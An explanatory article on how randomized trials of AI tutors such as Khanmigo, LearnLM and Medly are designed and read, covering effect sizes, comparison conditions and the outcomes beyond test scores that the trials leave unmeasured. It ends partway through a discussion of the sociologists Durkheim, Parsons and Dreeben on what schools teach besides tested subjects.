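# What test scores leave out when AI tutors are evaluated

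## What is an AI tutor, and how is its effect on learning tested?

An AI tutor is software that explains, questions and gives feedback to a pupil in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce fluent replies. Older maths software could mark an answer wrong and show a prewritten hint. A language model can respond to the particular mistake a pupil made, or to a question in the pupil's own words. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) points out that each extra exchange costs next to nothing. Schools are interested mainly because intensive tutoring by a human often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year.

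Researchers have run a number of trials of AI tutors, and the main result is usually a single number, the gain on a test. To decide whether to adopt a tutor, a school needs to know how pupils used it, what the comparison group did meanwhile, and what sort of test they all sat. It also needs to know what the researchers didn't measure, since schools do more than raise test scores.

### One pupil's session

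The school district in Hamilton County, Tennessee, sends middle-school pupils who are behind in maths to a daily remedial block of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight led by a teacher or specialist. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low studied what happened when some of these groups spent the block using Khan Academy, a practice website, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo.

The pupil logs in to a site that has already imported her latest scores from the district's screening test and uses them to choose exercises at her level. She reads a problem and types an answer. If she gets stuck, she can open a chat window, press a "Tutor Me" button beside the one that moves on to the next question, or click a ready-made request for help. Khan Academy configured Khanmigo to withhold answers, so she gets a hint or a question in reply. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a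 pupil who had entered 48 was asked how he or she got there. The pupil typed 6 × 8 and received an explanation that this gives the area of a rectangle, along with a question about the next step for a triangle. The teacher can follow the group's progress on a dashboard.

A pupil can get a problem wrong and guess again without writing in the chat. Researchers use the term help-seeking for asking a teacher, classmate or tool for help when stuck, and here pupils choose whether to do it after each mistake. For most of the trial, pupils had to click an icon to open the chat. In late January 2026, Khan Academy changed it to open by itself.

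### Four arrangements under one name

The Tennessee pupil works alone with the AI tutor, in the sense that no adult reads or changes its messages before she sees them. Other trials give adults a different role, but people call all of them "AI tutoring". The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a 2026 brief from Stanford University, sorts the tools by how much human interaction each one preserves, which is a sensible way to classify them.

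*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on Eedi, a British maths platform. When a pupil got the opening question of a unit wrong, a hint appeared or a chat with a tutor opened. In some of the chats, LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, drafted each message, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced the draft before the pupil saw it. LearnLM had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and a description of the misconception behind it. The pupil's screen looked the same whether or not a model drafted the messages. The trial therefore tested a model and a teacher together, so it can't support the conclusion in the SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, a short summary of the study, that AI can work as a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

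In *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the AI helps human tutors and never interacts with pupils. The tutors teach maths by live chat and can press a button when a pupil makes a mistake. The tutor then sees three suggested replies and can pick one, edit it, ask for new ones or ignore them all.

The last arrangement puts the AI tutor inside an ordinary lesson. For a trial in Sierra Leone, the LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI trained teachers to run a lesson in four steps (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). The teacher introduces the objectives, pupils work through the content in pairs with Google's Gemini on a shared device, the class discusses what they found, and the teacher sums up. The teachers also wrote the starting prompts.

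These differences matter when interpreting a test gain. If a school buys the software used in the Sierra Leone trial but has pupils work with it alone, it is using the software in a way the trial did not test. The differences probably matter even more for what the tests leave out. A pupil in the Sierra Leone lesson has to deal with a partner, a class discussion and a teacher in one period, while a pupil alone with a chat window may not deal with anyone.

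### What a randomized trial compares

If a school let pupils volunteer for an AI tutor, the keen ones would sign up, and they would probably have scored higher anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. On average, the groups then start out alike in keenness, help at home and everything else, including things nobody measured. Researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the tool, as long as it is bigger than luck would produce. Small trials can still end up with unequal groups, so researchers usually also test the pupils at the start and adjust for their starting scores.

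Some trials randomly assign individual pupils. Others assign whole classes, grades or schools, which researchers call cluster randomization. This makes sense when a teacher can't easily run two different lessons in one room. Oreopoulos and Low randomly selected one or two of the three grades in each of 18 schools. The Sierra Leone team randomly selected half the maths classrooms within each school and grade.

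Wang and colleagues randomly assigned tutors to work with or without AI advice. Each pupil got whichever tutor was free, so the same child could have an AI-advised tutor one day and an ordinary one the next. The SCALE summary describes the pupils as randomly assigned, but the paper is clear that the tutors were. The Eedi trial first randomized pupils to tutoring or pre-written hints, then randomized each tutoring session to have LearnLM draft the messages or not.

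Switching back and forth like this is efficient because each pupil serves as his or her own comparison, but it limits what a study can measure. Wang and colleagues could not directly estimate the effect on end-of-year test scores, and the LearnLM Team and Eedi acknowledge that their design could not isolate the cumulative effect of working with the model. The same must hold for anything else that builds up slowly, such as a habit of giving up early. If every tutored pupil gets both versions, either version could have shaped a pupil's habits.

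A trial can measure the effect of being given a tool or the effect of using it. Suppose it randomly gives 100 pupils an AI tutor. Sixty use it and score 5 points higher as a result, while the other 40 gain nothing. The average gain over all 100 is 3 points. This is the assignment effect, which papers call "intent-to-treat". Dividing 3 by 0.6, the share of pupils who used the tutor, gives 5, the effect on actual users, or "treatment on the treated". This division is valid only if the offer itself had no effect on the 40 non-users. Comparing the 60 users directly with the 40 non-users would be worse, because it brings back the volunteering problem.

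Studying only the pupils who keep using a tool can easily mislead, as in Tennessee, where pupils leave the remedial block once their scores are good enough. If the tool works, more pupils leave, and a researcher who looked only at those still attending would be studying the ones it had helped least. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept every pupil in the analysis from the first term in the block onwards, although this meant averaging in pupils who no longer used the software. For a school whose pupils would behave like those in the trial, the assignment effect better predicts what will happen if it buys the tool. The effect on users is closer to what the tool can do when pupils actually use it.

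The gain is measured against a comparison condition, which is whatever the pupils without the AI tutor did in the same time, usually some other teaching or practice. In Tennessee, they had their usual remedial maths. Four of the 18 schools reported no practice software in those sessions, four used only software, and ten mixed software with other teaching. The AI group also had a more uniform practice programme, so a difference between the groups could not be attributed to the chat alone. The Eedi trial has two comparisons, one with written hints and one with a human tutor working without the model. Showing that an AI tutor does better than written hints is very different from showing that it does better than a human tutor.

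### What an effect size means

Tests use different scales, so researchers report the gap between groups as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average.

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a US Department of Education programme that reviews education research, gives a worked example in its handbook. One group averages 59.12 on a reading test and the other 54.34, a gap of 4.78 points. The standard deviation within the groups is 11.94. Dividing the gap by the spread gives 0.40 SD. (The handbook also multiplies by a correction for small samples, here 0.99, which changes almost nothing.)

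To get a feel for the number, one can turn it into percentiles. A pupil at the 50th percentile outscores half of the comparison group. Assuming a bell curve:

- A gain of 0.08 SD lifts that pupil above 53.2% of the comparison group, to about the 53rd percentile.
- A gain of 0.30 SD lifts the same pupil above 61.8% of the group, to about the 62nd.

A gain of 0.08 SD moves the middle pupil in a line of 100 typical pupils past about three others, and a gain of 0.30 SD moves them past about twelve. Pupils far from the middle move up less, because fewer others are near them. The smaller gain would move a pupil from the 10th percentile to about the 11th, and the larger one to the 16th. This matters when a trial enrols only pupils who are behind.

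An effect size of 0.08 falls below 0.2, where "small" begins in the conventional labels proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that these labels mislead in education, because effects that look small by Cohen's standards are large compared with what most programmes achieve in real schools. He also recommends considering cost, because a small gain from a cheap tool can be better value than a larger one from an expensive programme.

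Effect sizes are less comparable than they look because they depend on which spread of scores the researchers divide by. A gain of 2 points is 0.20 SD with a spread of 10, but 0.16 SD with a spread of 12.5. Pupils in a remedial group tend to have more similar scores than pupils across a whole district, so dividing by the group's spread gives a larger effect size. Oreopoulos and Low report effect sizes using both the narrower and the wider spread.

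### Three kinds of test

The quickest measure is how pupils do in practice while the AI is available. On Eedi, the pupil retries the same question straight after the chat. This shows whether the help got the pupil past the mistake, but a pupil can also pass by picking up the answer from the chat. The LearnLM Team and Eedi therefore also looked at the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered before getting any help with it. Wang and colleagues used the "exit ticket", a short check that a pupil must pass to go on to the next lesson. Tests are harder to distinguish from practice when they allow AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a trial with 7,200 students, left classes with such exams out of its analysis of learning, presumably because a score there would reflect the student and the software together.

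A researcher-made test taken without the AI soon after practice is a fairer check of what pupils retained. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment in the same Tennessee district, pupils took one a week later, on both practised and unpractised material. Because such a test closely matches what the tool taught, it can detect modest learning in a short trial, but the match can also make it unfair. The What Works Clearinghouse rejects "overaligned" measures, which favour one group for reasons other than useful learning, for example because the test uses a reading passage that only that group had seen. It also marks a measure as not independent if the study's authors made it and it is not in broader use, and it never treats a developer's own measure as independent in a study of that developer's product. When Google tested its own product, Gemini, in Sierra Leone, it addressed this by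 hiring an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

A standardized test months later is the most demanding of the three. All pupils in a district or state take the same kind of test under the same conditions, and it isn't designed around the AI tutor. The Tennessee trial used MAP, a test the district gives all its pupils three times a year. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second British trial, a 12-week study that will measure learning with an assessment from another company, Renaissance. These tests cover far more than pupils can practice in a few weeks, so a real gain on one topic may hardly show.

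There are good reasons to judge AI tutors by test scores. Maths and reading matter in themselves, the tests are cheap because schools already run them, and parents and officials can compare results across schools without having to trust the developer.

### Outcomes that the tests do not set out to measure

A randomized trial can measure more than test scores. The What Works Clearinghouse counts attitudes and behaviours as outcomes, along with knowledge and skills. A classroom example can explain three useful terms for what else a trial might measure. A boy at the board has just got a fractions problem wrong for the second time.

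Non-cognitive skills are persistence, self-control, motivation, cooperation and similar traits that achievement tests are not designed to measure. Many researchers call them social-emotional skills. The boy's willingness to rub out his working and try a third time is one example. It may well help him on the next maths test, but his score will not show it separately.

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave that people uphold by reacting when someone breaks it. For example, a class may have a norm against laughing at wrong answers. When a new pupil laughs at one, the other pupils go quiet and the teacher briefly stops the lesson.

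Socialization is the process by which people learn the norms and roles of the groups they live in. The new pupil goes through it over the following weeks. She stops laughing, and by the end of term she frowns when somebody else laughs. None of this is in a lesson plan, but sociologists have long held that it is a large part of what schools do.

If the boy had made the same mistake in a chat window, no classmate would have seen it, and he might have found it easier to try again. But the new pupil would have had one less chance to learn how the class treats mistakes.

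## What have randomized trials of AI tutors found, and which outcomes did they record?

The longest school trial of an AI tutor found a small gain in maths. Shorter trials have often found larger gains on narrower tests, but in one of them, pupils who had used an unrestricted chatbot later did worse than pupils who had no AI. Every trial here recorded test scores, while records of other outcomes are less complete and come mostly from the software's logs.

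### A small gain over two years

The Khanmigo trial in Hamilton County followed just under 2,500 pupils in remedial maths, and Oreopoulos and Low believe that no experiment on AI tutoring in public schools has run longer. Of its 53 clusters, each a single grade in one school, 28 were randomly assigned to Khanmigo and 25 to the usual remedial lessons, and these assignments held for both years. In effect, the trial compares pupils in different grades at the same school, such as sixth- and seventh-graders, after adjusting for each pupil's score at the start of term and for general differences between grades.

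On MAP, the district's standardized test, pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than pupils in the comparison grades, or about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) over a school year. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised for about twice as many hours. The extra practice may explain the improvement, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

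If the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the main result about 4% of the time by the usual calculation, and about 5% by a method better suited to a small number of clusters. The data are consistent with gains from almost nothing to about 2.5 ranks per term. So there is reasonable evidence that the programme helped, and good evidence that the average gain was not large.

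Oreopoulos and Low also estimate an effect of 0.14 SD for a pupil who takes part for a full year. They divide the second-year result, 0.084 SD, by the participation rate, 0.61. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades spent about 61% of that year's terms in the remedial block, since many scored well enough to leave. The division assumes that the programme did nothing for pupils in the terms after they left, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some of the benefit.

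The 0.14 SD figure describes second-year participants, not everyone who was given the tool, and some of the schools used no software in the comparison sessions. Khan Academy is therefore only partly right to suggest on its blog that the figure can be read as the benefit of its product over other educational software.

Even the smaller figure looks good next to the price. The licence costs about $15 per pupil per year, and the district already paid for the staff. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, at several thousand dollars per pupil. Khanmigo therefore buys far more test gain per dollar, although human tutoring still buys far more per pupil. Nobody could make this comparison without a common yardstick, which is a real advantage of test scores. (A district that buys only the licence may see less, because the research team also supported the schools.)

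### How much of the gain came from the chat?

No group in the trial got the same practice programme without the chat, so the trial can't isolate what the AI added.

Oreopoulos and Low instead compare their result with an earlier study of Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo, by Eames and colleagues (2026), which used the same test. Eames and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in classes that were especially good at turning practice into mastered skills. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades logged about 10.8 hours in the second year. Practice without AI for that long would predict a gain between these two values:

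- 10.8 × 0.0047 = 0.05 SD
- 10.8 × 0.0086 = 0.09 SD

The trial's 0.084 SD falls inside this range, so practice alone could explain all of it.

The chat may have helped, because 0.084 is near the top of the range even though the remedial block consists of weaker pupils. Eames and colleagues found that weaker pupils gain less per hour. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the good result to supervised practice at a fixed time. The evidence can't settle whether the chat helped, partly because Eames and colleagues did not assign practice at random.

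Differences among the Khanmigo pupils are consistent with the per-hour comparison. Pupils who mastered one more skill per week scored about 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Pupils who chatted more also scored slightly higher, but not after adjusting for the number of skills they mastered. These are only correlations, since keen pupils may both practise and chat more.

### What pupils typed to Khanmigo

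Pupils hardly used the chat, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it did much. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils in 16 schools to their exercise records, covering about 100,000 sessions. A session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

Almost all the pupils (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil sent one on only a third of the days they practised. Pupils made mistakes in 56,362 sessions and wrote to Khanmigo in 9,362 of them (17%). When they wrote after a mistake, the median conversation had three messages from the pupil.

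Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages into five types, using fixed rules for some and a language model for the rest:

- 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, such as a number with no explanation.
- 24.2% were clicks on ready-made requests for help.
- 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
- 12.6% were low-effort messages, such as "idk" or a request for the answer.
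- 9.3% had nothing to do with the maths, such as requests for jokes.

The largest group is hard to interpret because a pupil who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible or simply answering the question. Khanmigo's many short questions invite short replies. The 14.5% figure is more informative because it shows how rarely pupils put their own thinking into words.

Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to Khan Academy's chat after it began opening automatically in January 2026, so having to open it was apparently not the main obstacle to use. Trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools have also found very low use.

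These logs contain evidence of things that a maths test doesn't measure. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a pupil who has got a question wrong asks for the answer, saying there is no point in doing it again. One exchange is only a small piece of evidence about persistence, but thousands could show whether pupils become more or less willing to try again over a year.

But the chat logs can't show whether Khanmigo changed this willingness, because only the Khanmigo pupils have them. A pupil in a comparison grade who gave up on a problem or asked a neighbour for help left no equivalent record. Oreopoulos and Low also did not measure how often pupils in either group asked the teacher, so the trial would not detect whether the chat replaced some of those requests or encouraged more.

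### The survey in the first plan

Economists often register a trial on a public website before it starts, so that readers can check whether the researchers reported what they planned to measure. *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), the Khanmigo trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, lists maths and English test scores as the main outcomes. The researchers also aimed to survey pupils in both groups, on seven-point scales, about their satisfaction with the two subjects and their attitudes towards school and life in general.

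For *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) added an analysis plan in May 2026 that named the MAP maths score as the primary outcome and the score on Tennessee's annual state maths test as the co-primary outcome. They dropped English, probably because the trial ended up covering only maths sessions. They also dropped the survey, and the August paper reports no survey results.

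Four of the five terms had already ended when the researchers filed this plan, so it is a weaker safeguard than one filed in advance. This matters little for the main result, because the MAP maths score was the obvious choice of outcome and the 2024 entry included maths scores from the start.

The missing survey matters more. Besides test scores, attendance at the sessions is the only outcome the paper compares between the groups that doesn't depend on Khan Academy or remedial placement, and it was 94% in both. Even a few crude questions would have allowed at least one comparison of what pupils thought of school.

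Khan Academy chooses exercises from pupils' MAP scores, so its practice may prepare them unusually well for that test. The state test has no such link to the platform, so it could show whether the gain carries over. Oreopoulos and Low had not yet added the state test results as of August 2026.

### The same software with and without AI

An experiment can isolate the AI's effect by giving everyone the same software and switching the AI on for only some. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* did this in Hamilton County in March 2026, with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in 20 schools. The pupils used NUMI, a practice platform the researchers built, for one class period of about 50 minutes.

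Each pupil watched a short video and then worked on exercises. Without AI, a wrong answer brought up a worked solution. With AI, a wrong answer could start a guided walk through the solution with short questions, and the pupil could also ask for a hint about the first step. Some pupils, also chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The team calls this the mastery rule and intended it to give pupils a reason to understand their mistakes.

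Among pupils without AI, the rule led to about 4.6 more completed questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three right in a row by almost 29 percentage points. A week later, pupils with the rule did no better on the test than those without it. A school that looked only at its dashboard would therefore have thought the rule was a success. Getting three in a row was a poor proxy outcome, meaning an early measure used in place of the later one that people care about.

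After a mistake, pupils under the mastery rule were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right if they had the AI. They also needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer to do so. These numbers should be interpreted with caution because the AI affected which pupils made mistakes.

The test a week later had only four questions, two of them on material the pupil had practised. Under the mastery rule, 40.2% of pupils with AI answered the practised question from the first exercise correctly, against 37.0% of pupils without it. Chance would produce a gap like that about 6 or 7% of the time. The two groups did about the same on the matching question about material they hadn't practised, as expected if the AI helped with the practised topic. Without the mastery rule, the AI made almost no difference to test results.

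The AI probably helped a little, in one arrangement and on one question. The trial lasted only one class period. A longer trial might find a larger benefit, or it might find that the slower pace leaves pupils with too little practice.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned high-school pupils in Türkiye to practise maths without AI, with an open chat with GPT-4 (an OpenAI model), or with a restricted version designed to tutor. Both AI groups solved more problems during practice than the group without AI, and the gain was larger with the restricted tutor. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the open chat did worse than those who had practised without it, while those who had used the restricted tutor did about as well as the no-AI group.

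This is strong evidence for judging AI tutors by tests that pupils take without the AI. Practice scores alone would have made the open chat look like a success. The result also shows that the design of the tool matters a lot, since the underlying model was the same.

Restricting the chatbot does not always lead to better results, however. A review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published by Stanford's SCALE Initiative in November 2026, describes newer experiments in which US college students learned unfamiliar material better with general-purpose chatbots than without them. In another experiment, students who got the answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than students whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. Students in these experiments may have been using the chatbot to understand something new, while the Turkish pupils could use it to get through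 set exercises, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

### An AI tutor against a person

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a British trial that compared chats drafted by LearnLM with chats written by qualified teachers, a harder comparison than a worked solution. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Of these, 91 got written hints after a mistake and 74 got chats, some drafted by LearnLM and some written by a teacher alone.

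| Success after a mistake | Written hint | Teacher alone | LearnLM, checked by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were much better than hints at getting pupils past the mistake. The second row is the better guide to learning because pupils had no help with the question. LearnLM's result there was 5.5 percentage points higher than the teachers', with an estimated range from 1.4 points in the teachers' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The estimated probability that LearnLM did better is 93.6%.

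The trial may understate the difference. Three of the five teachers interviewed mentioned learning something about teaching from LearnLM's drafts, and they could have used it when writing on their own.

The trial also recorded the teachers' edits, which changed 926 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. When the teachers reviewed the drafts again after the trial, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The most common reason for an edit was pace, which accounted for 44.3% of them. LearnLM often asked pupils why an answer was right, and it kept asking after they had lost patience. One teacher described pupils who had the answer and just wanted to go. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil whom the teacher had already helped twice.

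These edits show that experienced teachers thought the drafts lacked a sense of when a child has had enough and some recognition of who the child is. But the pupils saw only the corrected messages, so the trial didn't test how unedited drafts would have affected their patience or their willingness to ask for help again. Nor did it test what happens when a school removes the teacher to save money.

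The team asked pupils how helpful the support was. Those with chats rated it 3.9 out of 5 on average, and those with hints 3.6. Only 27 pupils, about one in six, replied, so the difference is very weak evidence that pupils found chats more helpful.

Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, gave Harvard undergraduates one physics lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low report that the AI tutor roughly doubled the students' gains on a test given immediately afterwards. This is a striking result against a good comparison, but it comes from two lessons at a university whose students are unusually good at learning on their own. The immediate test couldn't measure how much students remembered later. An active class also gives students practice in arguing about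 physics with each other, which a physics test would not measure.

### Choosing the next exercise

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing exercises for pupils who all used the same AI tutor. The pupils took a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Half the pupils worked through exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each exercise.

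After each exercise, the algorithm updates its estimate of how well the pupil has mastered the topic. It uses the number of serious attempts the pupil needed and the quality of the pupil's conversation with the tutor, both judged by a language model. Then it simulates many possible sequences of exercises and gives the pupil the first exercise of the best one. A pupil's chat can therefore help the algorithm choose exercises even when it doesn't teach the pupil anything.

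At the end, 770 pupils sat a written exam in person, with no devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher. The gain was 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for pupils who already knew some Python. (The course had 1,047 participants. The researchers left out those who dropped out or whom they had flagged for cheating, among others, and found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.)

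The researchers equate the 0.15 SD effect with "six to nine months" of schooling. They assume that pupils in a strong school system gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a normal school year, which makes 0.15 SD half to three quarters of a year's gain. The conversion is shaky because these benchmarks are based on general skills, not on an exam for a course that pupils have just taken. Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, that it was "not a perfect estimate".

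Most of the gain seems to come from effort. Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, but pupils with the adaptive order worked longer on each one. According to The Hechinger Report, they spent about an hour per module, while the others spent half an hour or less. Over ten modules, that is about five extra hours. Chung and colleagues estimate that the extra time and attempts account for nearly all the gain, though they note that they did not assign effort at random.

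Longer effort could be a good sign in itself if the pupils were learning to stick with hard problems, but it could also just be five hours they would have spent on something else. We can't tell which from the exam scores. The researchers surveyed the pupils' motivation at the start of the course, but only to describe the groups and adjust the estimates, and the paper's main results include no second survey at the end. The pupils were also volunteers who could use the certificate in college applications, so an algorithm that keeps them working may not do the same for a pupil who has been sent to a remedial class.

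### Recorded outcomes, side by side

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English pupils take at 16. Pupils used Medly for about 30 minutes a week for four weeks, while the comparison group revised the same topic however they liked. The Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher.

That is four or five times the Khanmigo gain per year, after about two hours of use. Much of the difference probably comes from the test, which had five questions on the topic pupils had been revising. An AI marked the answers, and the class teacher, who may well have known which pupils had used Medly, checked them. Almost a third of the pupils who took the first test did not take the second, and more of those who dropped out were in the comparison group. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary,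 which seems right.

The table compares these recent school trials.

| Trial | Pupils | Length | Comparison condition | Test | Recorded besides test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo (Oreopoulos and Low) | Just under 2,500, aged about 11 to 14, US | Two school years | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | District's standardized test; state test to follow | Both groups: attendance at sessions. Khanmigo group: practice time, skills mastered, chat messages |
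| LearnLM (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | 165, aged 13 to 15, UK | Seven weeks | Written hints; teachers chatting without AI | Questions on the practice platform | Teachers' edits, surveys and interviews; pupil ratings of helpfulness (27 replies) |
| NUMI (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*) | More than 6,000, aged about 11 to 14, US | One class period | Same software without AI | Four questions a week later | Time, attempts, recovery after mistakes |
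| Python course (Chung and colleagues) | 770 in high school, Taiwan | Five months | Same AI tutor, fixed order of exercises | Written exam without devices | Motivation at the start; time, attempts, quality of chats |
| Medly (Harrison and colleagues) | 929 at the start, 644 at the end, England | Four weeks | Revision with materials of the pupil's choice | Five questions on the topic | Medly group: number of questions answered. Teachers: a survey (6 of 39 replied) |

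The last column mostly lists things that software records automatically. Some of these are useful. NUMI and the Python course logged time and attempts in both groups, so researchers could compare how pupils in each group responded to difficulty. But these records cover only what pupils did on screen. The main results of these five trials include nothing on how pupils got on with their classmates or class teachers, or on whether they behaved differently in other lessons.

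Trials rely on test scores partly because they are easier to collect than survey answers. In the Khanmigo trial, about 83% of the pupil records for each term had a test score at both the start and the end, because the district tests every pupil. Only one pupil in six answered the LearnLM survey. A response rate that low can easily make the results misleading, since the pupils who reply are probably not typical. Researchers who want good data on motivation or conduct have to set aside lesson time to collect it, or use records that schools already keep.

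The next NUMI study will record some outcomes besides test scores. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* gives a registration number for its experiment, but the number leads to an AEA RCT Registry entry, *NUMI* (2026), that was filed in May 2026, two months after that experiment, and describes a new trial. The trial is planned for the 2026–27 school year with about 1,800 pupils. Its secondary outcomes include course grades, how often pupils keep working after a mistake and, if the district can supply the data, school attendance. Grades and attendance reflect behaviour that a maths test doesn't. However, each pupil will switch between versions of the software every trimester, which makes slow changes in habits hard to detect.

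Other trials are getting larger. The *Teaching with Gemini* trial in Sierra Leone enrolled 1,763 pupils in 12 schools, and Eedi's second trial has 1,525 pupils in ten schools. Larger samples would help detect effects on non-cognitive skills as well as on maths, since effects on attitudes and behaviour could also be small, but only if the trials measure them.

### Eleven papers out of 52

A handful of trials could be unrepresentative, but a November 2026 review by Walker and colleagues covers more. They went through a repository that held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June and kept only studies that gave strong evidence of cause and effect, most of them randomized trials. This left 52 papers, up from 20 in their March review.

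Of these 52, 11 measured a social-emotional outcome, up from 3, but this category includes tools built specifically to support students' wellbeing. Walker and colleagues caution that studies of these tools provide very little evidence about how regular use of AI for schoolwork affects pupils' social and emotional growth.

In one study, using a wellbeing app for six weeks improved US college students' resilience and sense of social connection but had no significant effect on their depression, anxiety or stress. In another, 134 university students discussed their social dilemmas with an AI companion every day for two weeks and became more confident in social situations than students who kept a journal. We can infer little from either result about a twelve-year-old who does maths with a chatbot instead of with a teacher and seven classmates. The review includes a trial closer to school, in which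 giving teachers an AI tool lowered their pupils' motivation.

The review may have missed studies in psychology and education journals, where social-emotional outcomes are probably more common, because the repository consists mainly of preprints and a language model did the first round of screening. Most of the newly added papers also come from universities rather than schools. The Khanmigo paper came out in August, after the review's cut-off. Including it would raise the total to 53 and leave the number with social-emotional outcomes at 11.

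## What do schools teach besides the tested subjects?

The trials of AI tutors recorded little beyond test scores and software logs. How much that matters depends on what else pupils learn at school, which sociologists have studied for more than a century. They usually say that children learn how to behave in a large organisation, such as turning up on time, waiting, following rules that apply to everyone and putting up with other people judging their work. Most of them thought that children pick this up from the way adults run schools, not from lessons. The idea is plausible and has had distinguished supporters, but they produced less evidence for it than one might expect.

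### Durkheim on discipline

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim lectured on moral education at the Sorbonne in 1902–03. French state schools were shutting out the influence of the Church, and he wanted a morality that teachers could base on reason instead of religion. *Moral Education* (Durkheim, 1961), the English edition of the lectures, describes three elements of morality.

Discipline comes first, and it combines regular habits with respect for authority. A disciplined person behaves in much the same way whenever the same situation comes up, because a rule requires it. Durkheim thought discipline was good for the person as well as for society, since people with unlimited desires can never satisfy them.

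The second element is attachment to a group. In Durkheim's example, a man who looks after his health just to stay alive is prudent, but his conduct has moral value if he does it because his family needs him. The third is autonomy, which for Durkheim means understanding the reasons for a rule well enough to accept it freely instead of obeying it blindly.

Durkheim argued that families couldn't teach all this because the modern family is too small and too affectionate. Its members know each other intimately and settle most things by give and take, so a tired child gets let off. A school class is bigger, and its members are there because of their age or job rather than affection, so its rules about punctuality, homework and not disturbing others can't bend so easily. He saw the class as a small society with its own morality, halfway between the warmth of home and the colder duties of public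 life.

One of Durkheim's arguments is effectively about tutoring. He objected to a proposal to keep secondary pupils with the same teacher for several years, arguing that a child would end up as a copy of that one adult. As evidence that young children are highly suggestible, he cited an experiment by the psychologists Binet and Henry, in which pupils looked at a line and then had to find it among others. When the experimenter simply asked whether they were sure, 89% of the youngest group changed their answer. Durkheim wanted each child to have many teachers and to submit to impersonal rules instead of to a person.

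It is hard to know what he would have thought of an AI tutor. He would have liked that it applies rules impersonally, but it could also be the single voice a child listens to for years.

### Parsons and Dreeben on leaving the family

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued in *The School Class as a Social System* (1959) that the school class is the main agency of socialization from the first year of primary school until a person starts work or marries. Families, friends, churches and youth clubs also contribute, but he considered the class more important during those years.

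Parsons also thought that a school class socializes pupils and sorts them at the same time. One adult gives children of about the same age the same tasks and judges the results. Differences soon appear, and they look earned because everybody faced the same tasks. Pupils learn to value achievement and to accept that some people get further than others, while the school learns whom to steer towards college. He observed that in the early years teachers hardly separate good work from good conduct. They expect both of a "good pupil", but a maths test measures only the work.

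Parsons's student Robert Dreeben made the most specific claims, in *On What Is Learned in School* (1968). According to *What Schools Can Do that Families Can't*, by the education historian David Labaree (2020), Dreeben began with two kinds of relationship. Primary relationships, such as family and close friendship, involve the whole person, and people value them for their own sake. Secondary relationships, such as that between a customer and a shop assistant, are narrow and practical. Adults in modern societies need many secondary relationships, and a family is a poor place to practise them. Dreeben argued that school teaches four norms that make these relationships work. A ten-year-old girl with homework due on Friday can serve as an example.

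Independence means that a pupil has to do the work herself. If she copies it from a friend, the teacher calls this cheating, although at home her parents might praise the friend for helping. Schools give pupils separate tests and assignments. They also put so many children with each adult that no child can rely on the teacher all the time.

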